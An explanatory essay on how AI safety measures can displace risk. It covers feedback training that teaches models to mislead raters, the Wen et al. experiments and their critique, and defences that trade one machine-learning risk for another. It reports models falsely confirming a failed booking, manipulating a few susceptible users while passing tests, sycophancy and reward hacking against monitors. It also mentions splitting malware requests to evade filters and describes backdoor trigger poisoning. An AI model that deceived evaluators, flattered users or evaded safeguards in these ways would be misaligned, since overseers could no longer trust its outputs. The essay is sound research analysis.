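# Risk displacement in AI safety: when reducing one danger increases another

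## What it means for a risk to be displaced

Risk displacement occurs when a measure against one danger increases another. For example, someone asks a company's chatbot for help writing malware, the chatbot refuses, and the person gets it from another model. The company can count this as a prevented misuse, but the eventual victim is no safer. Until someone measures how often people do this, nobody can infer from the number of refusals how much harm they prevented.

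The refusal in this case is a safeguard, a term that covers refusals, filters and access rules meant to stop people misusing a model. Filters are separate programs that screen what the user sends or what the model sends back. Access rules limit who can use the model. Refusals mostly come from training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and at that stage it will continue a text about malware as readily as a recipe. Its developers then have people rate its answers and adjust the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. To save labour, they often train a second model to imitate the raters and do most of the scoring. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or feedback training for short. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a good rating a flawed proxy for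 good behaviour, since raters make mistakes and have biases.

The other model may well be an open-weight one. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers, where they can monitor use and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. They can also train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a person whom a closed model turns away can still use a capable one.

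### Gross and net reduction

An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems do what they should. Each agenda addresses a failure mode, which is a way an AI system or its use can go wrong. A threat model links that failure to catastrophe by describing how it leads to serious harm, and through whom. The usual estimate of an agenda's value is the share of catastrophic risk that comes from its threat model, multiplied by the fraction of that share the research would remove.

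*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an older forecast entered in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates about a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives by 2070. Roughly 6 percentage points of that come from humans losing control of an AI system and the other 6 from everything else, such as AI making other existential risks worse. An agenda that removed a third of the loss-of-control risk would therefore reduce the total by 2 points, or a sixth.

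Those 2 points are a gross reduction, meaning the fall in the targeted risk if nothing else changed in response. The calculation rests on the assumption, usually unstated, that the other 6 points stay fixed. Expert surveys don't settle whether they do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and expected severity was lower for all 24 in a scenario where companies and governments adopt cost-effective mitigations. The scenario bundles the mitigations together, so an expert could have allowed for side effects. But the survey produced one figure per risk, which doesn't show whether any single measure raised a risk it wasn't aimed at.

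Displaced risk is the risk that a measure itself causes to arise in another form, place, actor or time. Dividing it by the gross reduction gives the offset ratio, and then

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − offset ratio).

For the agenda above, with its gross reduction of 2 percentage points and a starting risk of 12%, the sums come out as follows.

| Offset ratio | Displaced risk (points) | Net reduction (points) | Total risk afterwards |
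|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 12.0% |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 12.4% |

At 0.3, the agenda keeps most of its advertised benefit. At 1 it achieves nothing overall, and above 1 it does net harm. But loss-of-control risk falls from 6 points to 4 in every row, so an evaluator who measured only that risk would record the same success each time.

Nobody has a trustworthy offset ratio for an alignment agenda, but some simpler devices have one. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998), whose title refers to harm caused by treatment, cites US government figures on car airbags. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, an offset ratio of about 0.01. Passenger-side airbags were much the same device, but they had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a ratio of about 0.2. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020)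 describes the remedy, which was to seat children in the back and build airbags that adjust to the occupant. This protected children without losing the protection for adults. An offset ratio describes a measure as people carry it out at the time, so a high ratio may be a reason to try redesigning the measure before dropping it.

### The causal test

Risk counts as displaced only if it is higher than it would have been without the measure. Wiener's example is the clean-up of toxic waste sites, where workers get hurt. Those workers would otherwise have held other jobs that also carry a risk of accidents, so only the difference between the two levels of risk should be weighed against the benefits to people living nearby. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar comparison for the release of open-weight models, called "marginal risk", which is how far a release raises the danger beyond what existing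 models and other technologies already pose.

In the malware case, the displaced risk is the extra misuse of open-weight models by people who turned to them because the company's model refused. People who were using an open-weight model all along do not count, however much damage they do. A rise in the misuse of open-weight models after the company tightened its refusals is therefore weak evidence of displacement by itself, because those models were improving over the same months and would have attracted more misuse anyway. Suppose the safeguard blocks 100 people who would otherwise have got working malware and used it once each. Forty of them try an open-weight model, and 25 end up with something equally damaging. The displaced risk is 25 attacks, and the offset ratio is 0.25. The safeguard prevented the other 75 attacks, since 60 people gave up and 15 tried the open-weight model and failed.

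No one can observe what would have happened without a safety measure. Wiener concedes this about regulation in general, where a proper test would require a model of a different regulatory history, but still thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, an early essay on the problem, grants that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. So displacement should not be assumed by default, and anyone who alleges it should provide some evidence.

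Risk shifts are easiest to overlook when they fall outside what the responsible party monitors. Wiener lists reasons why they often do: agencies have a single mission and narrow legal powers, specialists rarely talk to one another, and the people affected have no voice in the decision. A research group that measures only the failure mode it works on can miss shifts in much the same way.

### Graham and Wiener's four types

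The standard classification comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by Graham and Wiener. They call the danger a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and the danger it creates the countervailing risk. They classify cases by whether the countervailing risk is the same kind of risk as the target risk and whether it affects the same people.

| | Same people exposed | Other people exposed |
|---|---|---|
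| **Same kind of risk** | Offset | Transfer |
| **Different kind of risk** | Substitution | Transformation |

The malware case is an offset because the attack is of the same kind and threatens the same potential victims, whichever model helped write it.

Feedback training is an example of substitution. It makes a chatbot less likely to abuse its user or give dangerous instructions, but the chatbot may also flatter. Bengio and colleagues list this tendency, known as sycophancy, among the method's recognised problems. The same user who might once have been insulted over a bad plan for treating an illness may now be harmed by encouragement to follow it.

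Suppose a chatbot reliably refuses to write scam emails in English but is laxer in Swahili. (Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have found chatbots more prone to harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.) If a fraud gang responds by targeting Swahili speakers instead of English speakers, the risk has been transferred, because the same fraud now has different victims. If the gang was already defrauding both groups and merely continues to defraud Swahili speakers, no risk has been transferred.

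Transformation changes both the type of risk and the people who bear it. Developers can try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology to protect the public against an engineered pathogen, but this also limits some legitimate uses of that knowledge. If a vaccine project runs late as a result, patients with an ordinary disease are harmed. This example is hypothetical, as are the ones for offset and transfer.

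One measure can produce several types of displacement at once. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, discusses its chapter on American fuel-economy standards. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to run, so people drove more. The standards also made new cars more expensive, so people kept their older, less efficient cars for longer. Both responses are offsets because they reduced the fuel savings. Manufacturers met the standards partly by making cars smaller, which exposed occupants to more injury and death in crashes, a case of substitution.

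The offset ratio applies to all four types, not just the one that Graham and Wiener call an offset. It is fairly easy to calculate for an offset or a transfer, because both sides of the fraction are in the same unit, such as attacks or money lost to fraud. When the kind of harm changes, somebody has to choose a common scale. The book's chapter on drinking water, as Esty summarises it, compares the cancers that less chlorine would prevent with the infections it would allow, and finds that the infections would probably outweigh the gain. Counting deaths makes that comparison possible. In AI safety, the probability of catastrophe serves as a common scale for the gravest dangers, but it is a poor measure of harms such as flattery or a delayed vaccine, and a ratio based on it will leave them out.

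Risk-management standards use the word "transfer" differently, to mean passing on the consequences of a risk, as when an insurer agrees to bear a loss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) excludes this kind of transfer from its definition of mitigation, on the ground that transferring a risk does not itself reduce harm.

All four types are harms, but measures also have unintended benefits. Rascoff and Revesz argue in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that this kind of analysis attends to unintended harms and neglects unintended benefits. Wiener replies that the 1995 book had asked for both. An estimate that subtracts displaced risk also has to add any reductions in risks that the measure did not target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

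### Residual risk, better detection and measures that fail

Several other things can be mistaken for displacement. One is residual risk, the part of a danger that remains after a measure is applied. In the mitigation scenario of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts still gave all 24 risks a catastrophic probability above 5%, and five of them a probability above 10%. These figures are alarming, but they don't show displacement, because the dangers already existed and the mitigations had reduced them. Another is the effect of removing one of several separate dangers when any of them could happen first. More cases then end in one of the remaining dangers, even though those dangers are no greater in themselves.

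Better testing reveals more problems without changing how many there are. A developer that starts checking its models' written reasoning for signs of deception will record more deception in the first month than in the month before, when nobody looked. The developer can find out whether the deception is new by running the same check on its older models, if it has kept them.

A measure that does not work displaces no risk. If a filter fails to recognise requests for malware in the wording people already use, the requests go through as before. The gross reduction is zero, and the offset ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Suppose instead that the filter catches the usual wording, and users learn to get round it by breaking the task into innocent-looking pieces, a known trick. The filter has then had an effect, users have responded to it, and the offset ratio may be close to 1.

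Total harm is unchanged in both situations, so telling them apart requires looking at what users did. The difference matters to the developer because in one situation the filter is broken and needs fixing, while in the other it works but covers too little.

### A test case: risk-based regulation

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, claims that risk-based regulation of AI tends to displace harm rather than remove it. Such regulation sorts AI systems into categories of risk and puts stricter duties on the higher ones; the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. In Paz's account, harm moves from regulated to unregulated fields, from visible to opaque actors, from centralised to decentralised infrastructure, or from technical failures to organisational ones.

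Paz supports this with a scenario. A regulator classes software for hiring and credit decisions as high-risk and requires bias audits, documentation and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting each system into parts (one model to pre-filter, another to recommend, a person to sign off), none of which reaches the regulatory threshold alone. The audits miss the discrimination because they examine the parts separately, and it arises from how the parts work together. Small firms that cannot afford the compliance work leave the market, which benefits the large ones. Paz calls this pattern "repeatedly observed" but gives no examples or measurements.

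The mechanism is believable, since firms do have reasons to stay under a threshold. But the scenario combines two claims that would need separate evidence. The first is that the same applicants would suffer the same discrimination from a split-up system, which would be an offset. The second is that large firms would become more dominant. That would be a transformation, because it is a different harm to different people, and it could happen even if the rule sharply reduced discrimination.

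Compliance rates don't show how much discrimination occurs, so a researcher testing the claim about discrimination would have to measure it separately. One method is to send employers matched applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's apparent ethnicity, before and after the rule takes effect, and compare final rejection rates, whatever mix of software and people made the decisions. The gross reduction is the amount by which the audits would have reduced discrimination if all firms had kept their systems whole. Results from employers that did keep theirs whole can help estimate it. The displaced risk is the discrimination that split systems add back, plus any increase among employers who switched to methods the rule doesn't cover.

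The causal test requires a comparison group, such as similar employers in a country without such a rule, because hiring software is changing everywhere. It also requires some evidence that firms split their systems because of the rule. A cluster of products just below the threshold would be good evidence if it appeared after the rule took effect, and only where the rule applied. Paz recommends simulating how firms adapt. Simulations can show that such a response is possible, but they cannot provide the ratio for a real rule.

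Paz also argues that displaced harm escapes ordinary monitoring. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that harm has been displaced. If we treat low measured harm as a sign that the harm has gone elsewhere, no finding could count against the theory. Anyone testing the claim has to predict where the harm will appear, and then look there. If discrimination at the end of the hiring process fell by about as much as we would expect from the audits alone, the offset ratio for that harm would be near zero, and Paz would be wrong about that rule.

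## How feedback training can make misbehaviour harder to see

Feedback training can displace risk within a single model. Raters can reward only what looks good to them, so a model may stop making the mistakes they notice while keeping or acquiring others that they miss. The developer then records fewer errors, but this overstates the improvement because some errors have only become harder to see.

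### The argument in four steps

Feedback training makes a model more likely to give answers that score well with raters. The argument runs as follows:

1. The score depends on what the rater notices. A mistake that the rater overlooks costs nothing.
2. The model's score can therefore rise because its answers get better or because they look better.
3. The training algorithm cannot tell these apart. It strengthens whichever change is easier to learn, meaning the one that turns up sooner and more often in the model's attempts and raises the score when it does.
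4. So training that removes visible errors can leave unnoticed ones in place, and can turn some visible errors into unnoticed ones.

A model can learn to hide faults without intending to deceive anyone. If some of its answers happen to hide a fault and score higher as a result, training makes such answers more likely.

Errors that raters miss and training leaves in place are residual risk, even though they become a larger share of all errors. Risk is displaced only if training produces new errors that raters miss, or if raters stop catching errors they used to catch.

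Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The true reward measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, and assessing it usually takes experts with plenty of time. The human reward is the rating an ordinary person gives in limited time. The training reward is an automatic score that imitates the human rating and shares its weaknesses. Training raises the automatic score. If human ratings rise with it but true quality does not, anyone who checks the model by reading its answers will conclude that it has improved.

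### Early statements

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an older form of the problem. A system judges some action X to be the best available. Its designers dislike X, so they add a penalty that they think covers all actions of that sort. The system's next-best action may then be the one most like X that avoids the penalty. If designers forbid a happiness-maximising system from giving people heroin, it is likely to find another drug or trick that does much the same.

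In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky expects this to recur under three conditions. Something must be searching for whatever satisfies the original criterion. There must be too many possibilities for the designers to list everything close to X, unlike in noughts and crosses, where they can check every square. And the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win. Feedback training for open-ended conversation meets all three conditions, with the training algorithm doing the searching.

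X′ is harder to see than X because people write penalties for the faults they have noticed, which this account leaves out. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* centres on this loss of visibility. Engineers usually make a product safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others, and the customers are no better off. In Wentworth's machine learning example, people were training a robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to hold itself in front of the ball, which looked like a grip to the human observer.

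Wentworth calls feedback training "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment scheme Wentworth knows of that makes problems less visible. A commenter on the essay objected that such techniques partly fix problems and partly hide them, so the outcome depends on how much they do of each. Wentworth replied that companies will train away easily noticed problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so alignment researchers who work on the method add nothing to humanity's chances of survival. This reply is about who deserves credit for the fixes, and it leaves open how many problems the training fixes and how many it hides.

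### One hundred flawed answers

Suppose a model gives 100 flawed answers and reviewers notice the flaws in 70 of them. The developer trains the model on the reviewers' ratings and then gives it the same requests again. Training has fixed 40 of those 70 answers. Another 10 are still flawed, but reviewers no longer notice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed errors | 70 | 20 |
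| Unnoticed errors | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The developer can count only the errors that reviewers notice, and so sees a fall of 71% when the true fall is 40%. Even a developer who knew that reviewers used to catch 70% of errors, and scaled up the new count accordingly, would estimate that about 29 errors remained. That estimate is too low because reviewers now catch only a third of the errors, and 60 actually remain.

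Whether training reduces harm depends on how much more harm an unnoticed error does than a noticed one. If a noticed error does 1 unit of harm and an unnoticed one does k units, total harm was 70 + 30k before training and is 20 + 40k afterwards, a fall of 50 − 10k. Training therefore reduces harm if k is below 5 and increases it if k is above 5. When k is 1, harm falls from 100 to 60, and when k is 10, it rises from 370 to 420. The gross reduction is the 50 units of harm that training would have removed if it had fixed every error that people stopped noticing. The displaced risk is 10k, so the offset ratio is k/5.

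The value of k depends on how the model is used. A wrong release date for a film does about the same small harm whether or not anyone notices it, so k is close to 1. But if a pharmacist checks every dose a model suggests and corrects the mistakes they notice, noticed errors do almost no harm and k is enormous. Nearly all the harm then comes from unnoticed errors, which training has increased by a third.

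The developer might repeat the training until reviewers find nothing wrong. If the training keeps fixing four errors for each one it hides, it will fix 56 of the original 70 visible errors and hide 14. The model will still make 44 errors, but reviewers will find none of them. Wentworth thinks this is one of the most likely ways for a company building very advanced AI to fail.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

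The numbers above are invented. Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test with real evaluators, using two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, which averaged 34.

The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small, with about seven billion parameters each. For the reading task, the team tried two automatic raters. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other was a general one built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people who check code mostly write a few simple tests.

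Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The team paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
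|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific rater | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general rater | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators also kept trying, using the full three minutes for the reading task in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of them made more errors when judging the trained model.

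The team also trained the models on true correctness instead of imitated approval. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This comparison is the best evidence that the faulty reward, rather than training itself, caused the effect.

In the set-up with the task-specific rater, training moved about 24 of every 100 wrong answers from noticed to unnoticed and fixed almost none. The offset ratio is then k, so training does net harm whenever an unnoticed error is worse than a noticed one. An existing detector did little better than guessing on Wen's model, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

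### What the critics found in the code

The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the team's code and found that the automatic raters were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not know which answer was right. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It was therefore almost impossible for the model to become more accurate, and it could raise its score only by making its answers look better to the raters.

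The critics then repeated the training with the general rater. They gave the full passage to both the rater and the model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose. The original decline therefore depended partly on the older model or how the original team had prompted it.

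Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the new model's remaining mistakes would have been. A pessimistic assumption is that people would have accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen's team measured for the general rater, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. At those rates, accepted wrong answers rose from about 22 to about 35 in every 100 answers with the original accuracies, but would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 with the critics' accuracies. Training can therefore make each mistake harder to spot and still reduce the number that go unnoticed, if it prevents enough mistakes.

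The programming result has held up better. The code cut short about a third of the prompts and capped the length of programs, which may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to check. But the critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Wen's team stand by their claim in a reply on the same page. They write that they withheld the passage because people with little time can't check a long text against every answer either, and because many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

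Some real supervision resembles that, but a developer would normally let an automatic rater see the text a question is about. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about raters who cannot check an answer than about feedback training in general.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports a narrower claim, that feedback training weakens the link between what a model internally treats as true and what it asserts. Before feedback training, the tested model made unjustified positive claims in 20.9% of cases where the facts were unknown and 11.8% of cases where they were unfavourable. Training made overly positive claims more common and raised an index of indifference to truth by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results measure what a model asserts, and people may still notice when it is wrong.

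### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their evidence that this has happened in practice comes from training on the approval of users rather than the verdicts of paid raters. A user may want to hear something untrue, and the conversation gives the model clues about what that is.

Carroll had earlier helped to lead an experiment of this kind, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained small models on the reactions of simulated users. In one scenario, a booking failed without the customer seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. The team then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lie, but subtler manipulation replaced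 it, which the team judged harder to detect. The subtler manipulation corresponds to the 10 hidden errors in the example.

As another remedy, the team mixed ordinary safety examples into the training for simulated therapy conversations, up to 75% of the data. The model still encouraged harmful behaviour almost as much as before, but it looked safer on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The team also tried making only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and behave properly with everyone else, and its test scores were no different from the original model's. The users in all these experiments were language models, so the results show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so with real users.

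OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company released to customers on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

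The tests before release had generally looked good. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, as one would expect with a model that had learned to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it began withdrawing the update the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good.

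So approval and quality diverged in a widely used product, and the company's usual checks missed it. But the problem stayed hidden for only a few days, and users helped expose it, whereas Wentworth fears faults that nobody recognises until a disaster. We also can't calculate an offset ratio from this case, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how much each contributed.

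### Keeping errors visible

One possible remedy is to help raters notice more. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a judge model weaker than the one being trained. When the judge scored each solution after only reading it, the scores rose during training while the share of correct solutions fell. In the other setup, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received whatever part of the reward the solver lost.

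With the critic's help, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones as it had been at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under ordinary training and 77.3% when trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two. The gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training.

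This is evidence against Wentworth's view that rating outputs is bound to hide problems, at least where a critic can point to a faulty step. The critiques had to be kept short, because without a length limit the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that the players in a debate will probably end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them. But their limits of up to 150 words also prevented the critic from explaining some points properly.

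More hopefully, honesty may be easier to learn than deception, because answering truthfully is one habit that works for every subject and every rater, whereas fooling people might take a different trick each time. Ratings on questions that people can check might then teach a model to be honest on questions that they can't. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes experiments by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on the judgements of weaker supervisors. On some tasks, but not all, the strong model did better than its supervisor, so it must have learned more than the supervisor's mistakes. The critics' rerun of the reading task is also encouraging, since that model learned to answer correctly once it had the passage.

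Feedback training can teach a model a general habit of honesty, but it can also teach a general habit of giving whatever answer the rater would approve of. Where raters make predictable mistakes, the second habit gets more reward than honesty. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one scenario often carried over to others. Either habit can spread this way, and which one does depends largely on whether the raters' mistakes form a pattern that a model can learn.

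The pattern of a detector's mistakes also matters when it is used to apply penalties. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated detectors with random errors worked better in training than real ones of similar measured accuracy, and that careful design reduced misbehaviour. The study tested one small model, and no method removed the misbehaviour completely without some loss of performance.

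Adding more checks helps only if they fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is still one in ten. Feedback training relies on raters recognising good work. When raters miss an error, auditors with the same blind spots will also miss it in the finished model.

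A developer who wants to know how many errors training has hidden needs a check that catches more errors than the raters do and plays no part in training. Experts could examine a random sample of answers from before and after training, without a time limit. Wen and colleagues needed the answer keys that came with both tasks to count the mistakes their evaluators missed.

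## Defences that change other risks in the same model

Training a model to remove one weakness changes parameters that its other behaviour also depends on, so an unrelated weakness may grow or shrink. A defence can therefore displace risk even when nobody adapts to it and no error becomes harder to see. In *SoK*, a survey of research on machine-learning security, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) use the term "unintended interaction" for cases where a defence that works against one risk also makes the model more or less susceptible to another. The term covers both displaced risk and diffusion of benefits.

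The survey deals mainly with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and it proposes overfitting and memorisation as the causes. A model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Memorisation concerns a single record. To measure it, a researcher trains the model many times with the record and many times without it, and compares how often the model gets that record right:

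memorisation = P(correct, record included) − P(correct, record left out).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the answer right only because it was trained on that record. Defences change how much a model overfits and which records it memorises, and many attacks exploit one or the other.

### How resisting manipulated inputs can cost privacy

Suppose a cancer clinic trains a classifier to diagnose scans. Someone could make the classifier misdiagnose a scan by altering it too slightly for a doctor to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training scan, the algorithm searches for the small alteration that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to diagnose the altered scan correctly.

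This can make it easier to find out whose scans the clinic used, an attack known as membership inference:

1. The classifier now has to be right about each training scan and about slightly altered versions of it.
2. If it has enough parameters, it does this partly by bending the boundary between diagnoses around individual training scans, and so memorises them.
3. New scans had no such influence on the boundary. The classifier's outputs for training scans and new scans therefore differ more than they did before.
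4. An attacker who has a copy of someone's scan submits it and checks how confident the classifier is. Unusual confidence suggests that the scan was in the training data, and so that its owner was a patient at the clinic.

The effect weakens with more training data and strengthens with a larger model. This trade-off is a risk transformation in Graham and Wiener's classification, because the defence protects patients awaiting a diagnosis but exposes the people in the training data to a different harm.

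The survey collects many other interactions, some of them beneficial.

| Defence | Target | Other risks that rise | Another risk that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Manipulated inputs | Membership inference; unequal accuracy across classes | False claims that the model is a stolen copy |
| Removing unusual training records | Poisoned training data | Membership inference; bias against minorities | Manipulated inputs |
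| Differential privacy (training with noise that limits each record's influence) | Membership inference | Unequal accuracy across groups; manipulated inputs | Inference of sensitive attributes |
| Fairness constraints | Discrimination | Membership inference; poisoned training data | Inference of sensitive attributes |

Several entries have exceptions. For instance, an attacker who knows which fairness method the developer used may still infer someone's ethnicity. Removing unusual records also shifts the privacy risk to other people, because once the most exposed records are gone, the retrained model memorises others, and the people they describe become easier to identify.

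Duddu and colleagues also try to predict untested interactions. They list how each defence changes factors such as the distance between training records and the decision boundary, and how each factor affects each risk. The method's predictions matched most of the published results, and experiments supported two new predictions. But the factors can have opposing effects. Adversarial training widens the gap between outputs for training records and new ones, which makes membership inference easier, but it also moves most training records away from the boundary, which makes membership inference harder. An expert has to decide which factor dominates, so the method is mainly useful for suggesting experiments.

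### Measuring interactions with Amulet

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present *AMULET*, a software library for testing how a defence against one kind of risk affects another. It provides attacks, defences and measurements for eight risks through one interface. They examined 11 earlier libraries and found none that could measure such effects.

Some of the first results are inconclusive. With census records, adversarial training changed an attacker's accuracy at inferring race or sex by about two percentage points. With photographs of faces, accuracy at inferring race rose from about 67% to 72% at one setting and returned to 68% at the next, while accuracy at inferring sex fell slightly. The defence hadn't worked well on the photographs, so the team drew no conclusion about its side effects.

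One team found that differential privacy greatly reduced the success of a poisoning attack, though it isn't designed to stop poisoning. The attack inserts a meaningless trigger word into some training examples and gives them all the same label, so that the trained model assigns that label to any text containing the trigger. The team tested a three-billion-parameter language model using 67,349 training examples. With 67 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time against the undefended model and 2.0% of the time under the stricter of two privacy settings. Under that setting, the success rate rose to 50.2% with 673 poisoned examples and 98.6% with 3,367.

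Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so it can suppress a few dozen malicious records but not thousands that all push the model the same way. As a defence against poisoning, it would therefore appear excellent if tested only on the smallest of these three attacks and useless if tested only on the largest. The stricter setting also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

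### Preference training, before and after

A model usually learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before it is trained on feedback about people's preferences (preference training). Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024, *More RLHF, More Trust?*) put four models with up to seven billion parameters through both stages, using a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested them before and after.

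| Behaviour tested | Average relative change |
|---|---|
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | 31% lower |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher |
| Accuracy on a test of truthfulness | 25% lower |
| Disclosure of private information | 12% higher |
| Toxic language | Little change |

The better ethics results and the worse bias results may both come from the models becoming more likely to say yes. The ethics test described 983 acts, all immoral, and asked whether each was against human morality, while the bias test asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype. Saying yes more often would therefore improve the ethics score and worsen the bias score. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models agree with users more, but they offer this only as an explanation for the bias.

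They attribute most of the added bias and lost truthfulness to fine-tuning, and most of the privacy leakage to the preference stage. Newer studies of sycophancy differ on which stage adds more. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that fine-tuning generally added more sycophancy than preference training did. In its test of political and philosophical opinions, the open model OLMo 3 became 8.0 points more sycophantic during fine-tuning, 2.2 during preference training and another 11.7 during a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. But in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 agreed with users more than twice as often after preference training as before. That study used a different test, and the size of the increase depended on the preference data used.

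The preference stage, which increased privacy leaks in 2024, can also reduce them. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) examined the open model Apertus and found that, in the 70-billion-parameter version, this stage reduced leaks in response to direct requests from 32% to 4%, although another kind of failure became more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) supports the earlier finding that truthfulness declines. It followed open models through the same stages and reports that training amplified confident false answers.

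### One safety instruction in 16 languages

Fukui (2026) claims in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that alignment can reduce harm in one language and increase it in another. In the experiments, language models played ten characters in a residential facility who faced growing pressure to accept sexual coercion over 15 turns. Fukui varied how many characters were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The study tested instructions given to a finished model, so it does not establish the effects of alignment training.

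The main outcome was an index of "collective pathology", which adds the frequency of private thoughts and sexual content and subtracts that of protective remarks. In 150 runs with Llama 3.3, instructing all ten characters instead of none lowered the index in English by 1.84 standard deviations. In Japanese it raised the index by 0.77 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui attributes the difference to appeals to group harmony, which left the coercion unchallenged and made up about 89% of protective remarks in Japanese, compared with 41% in English.

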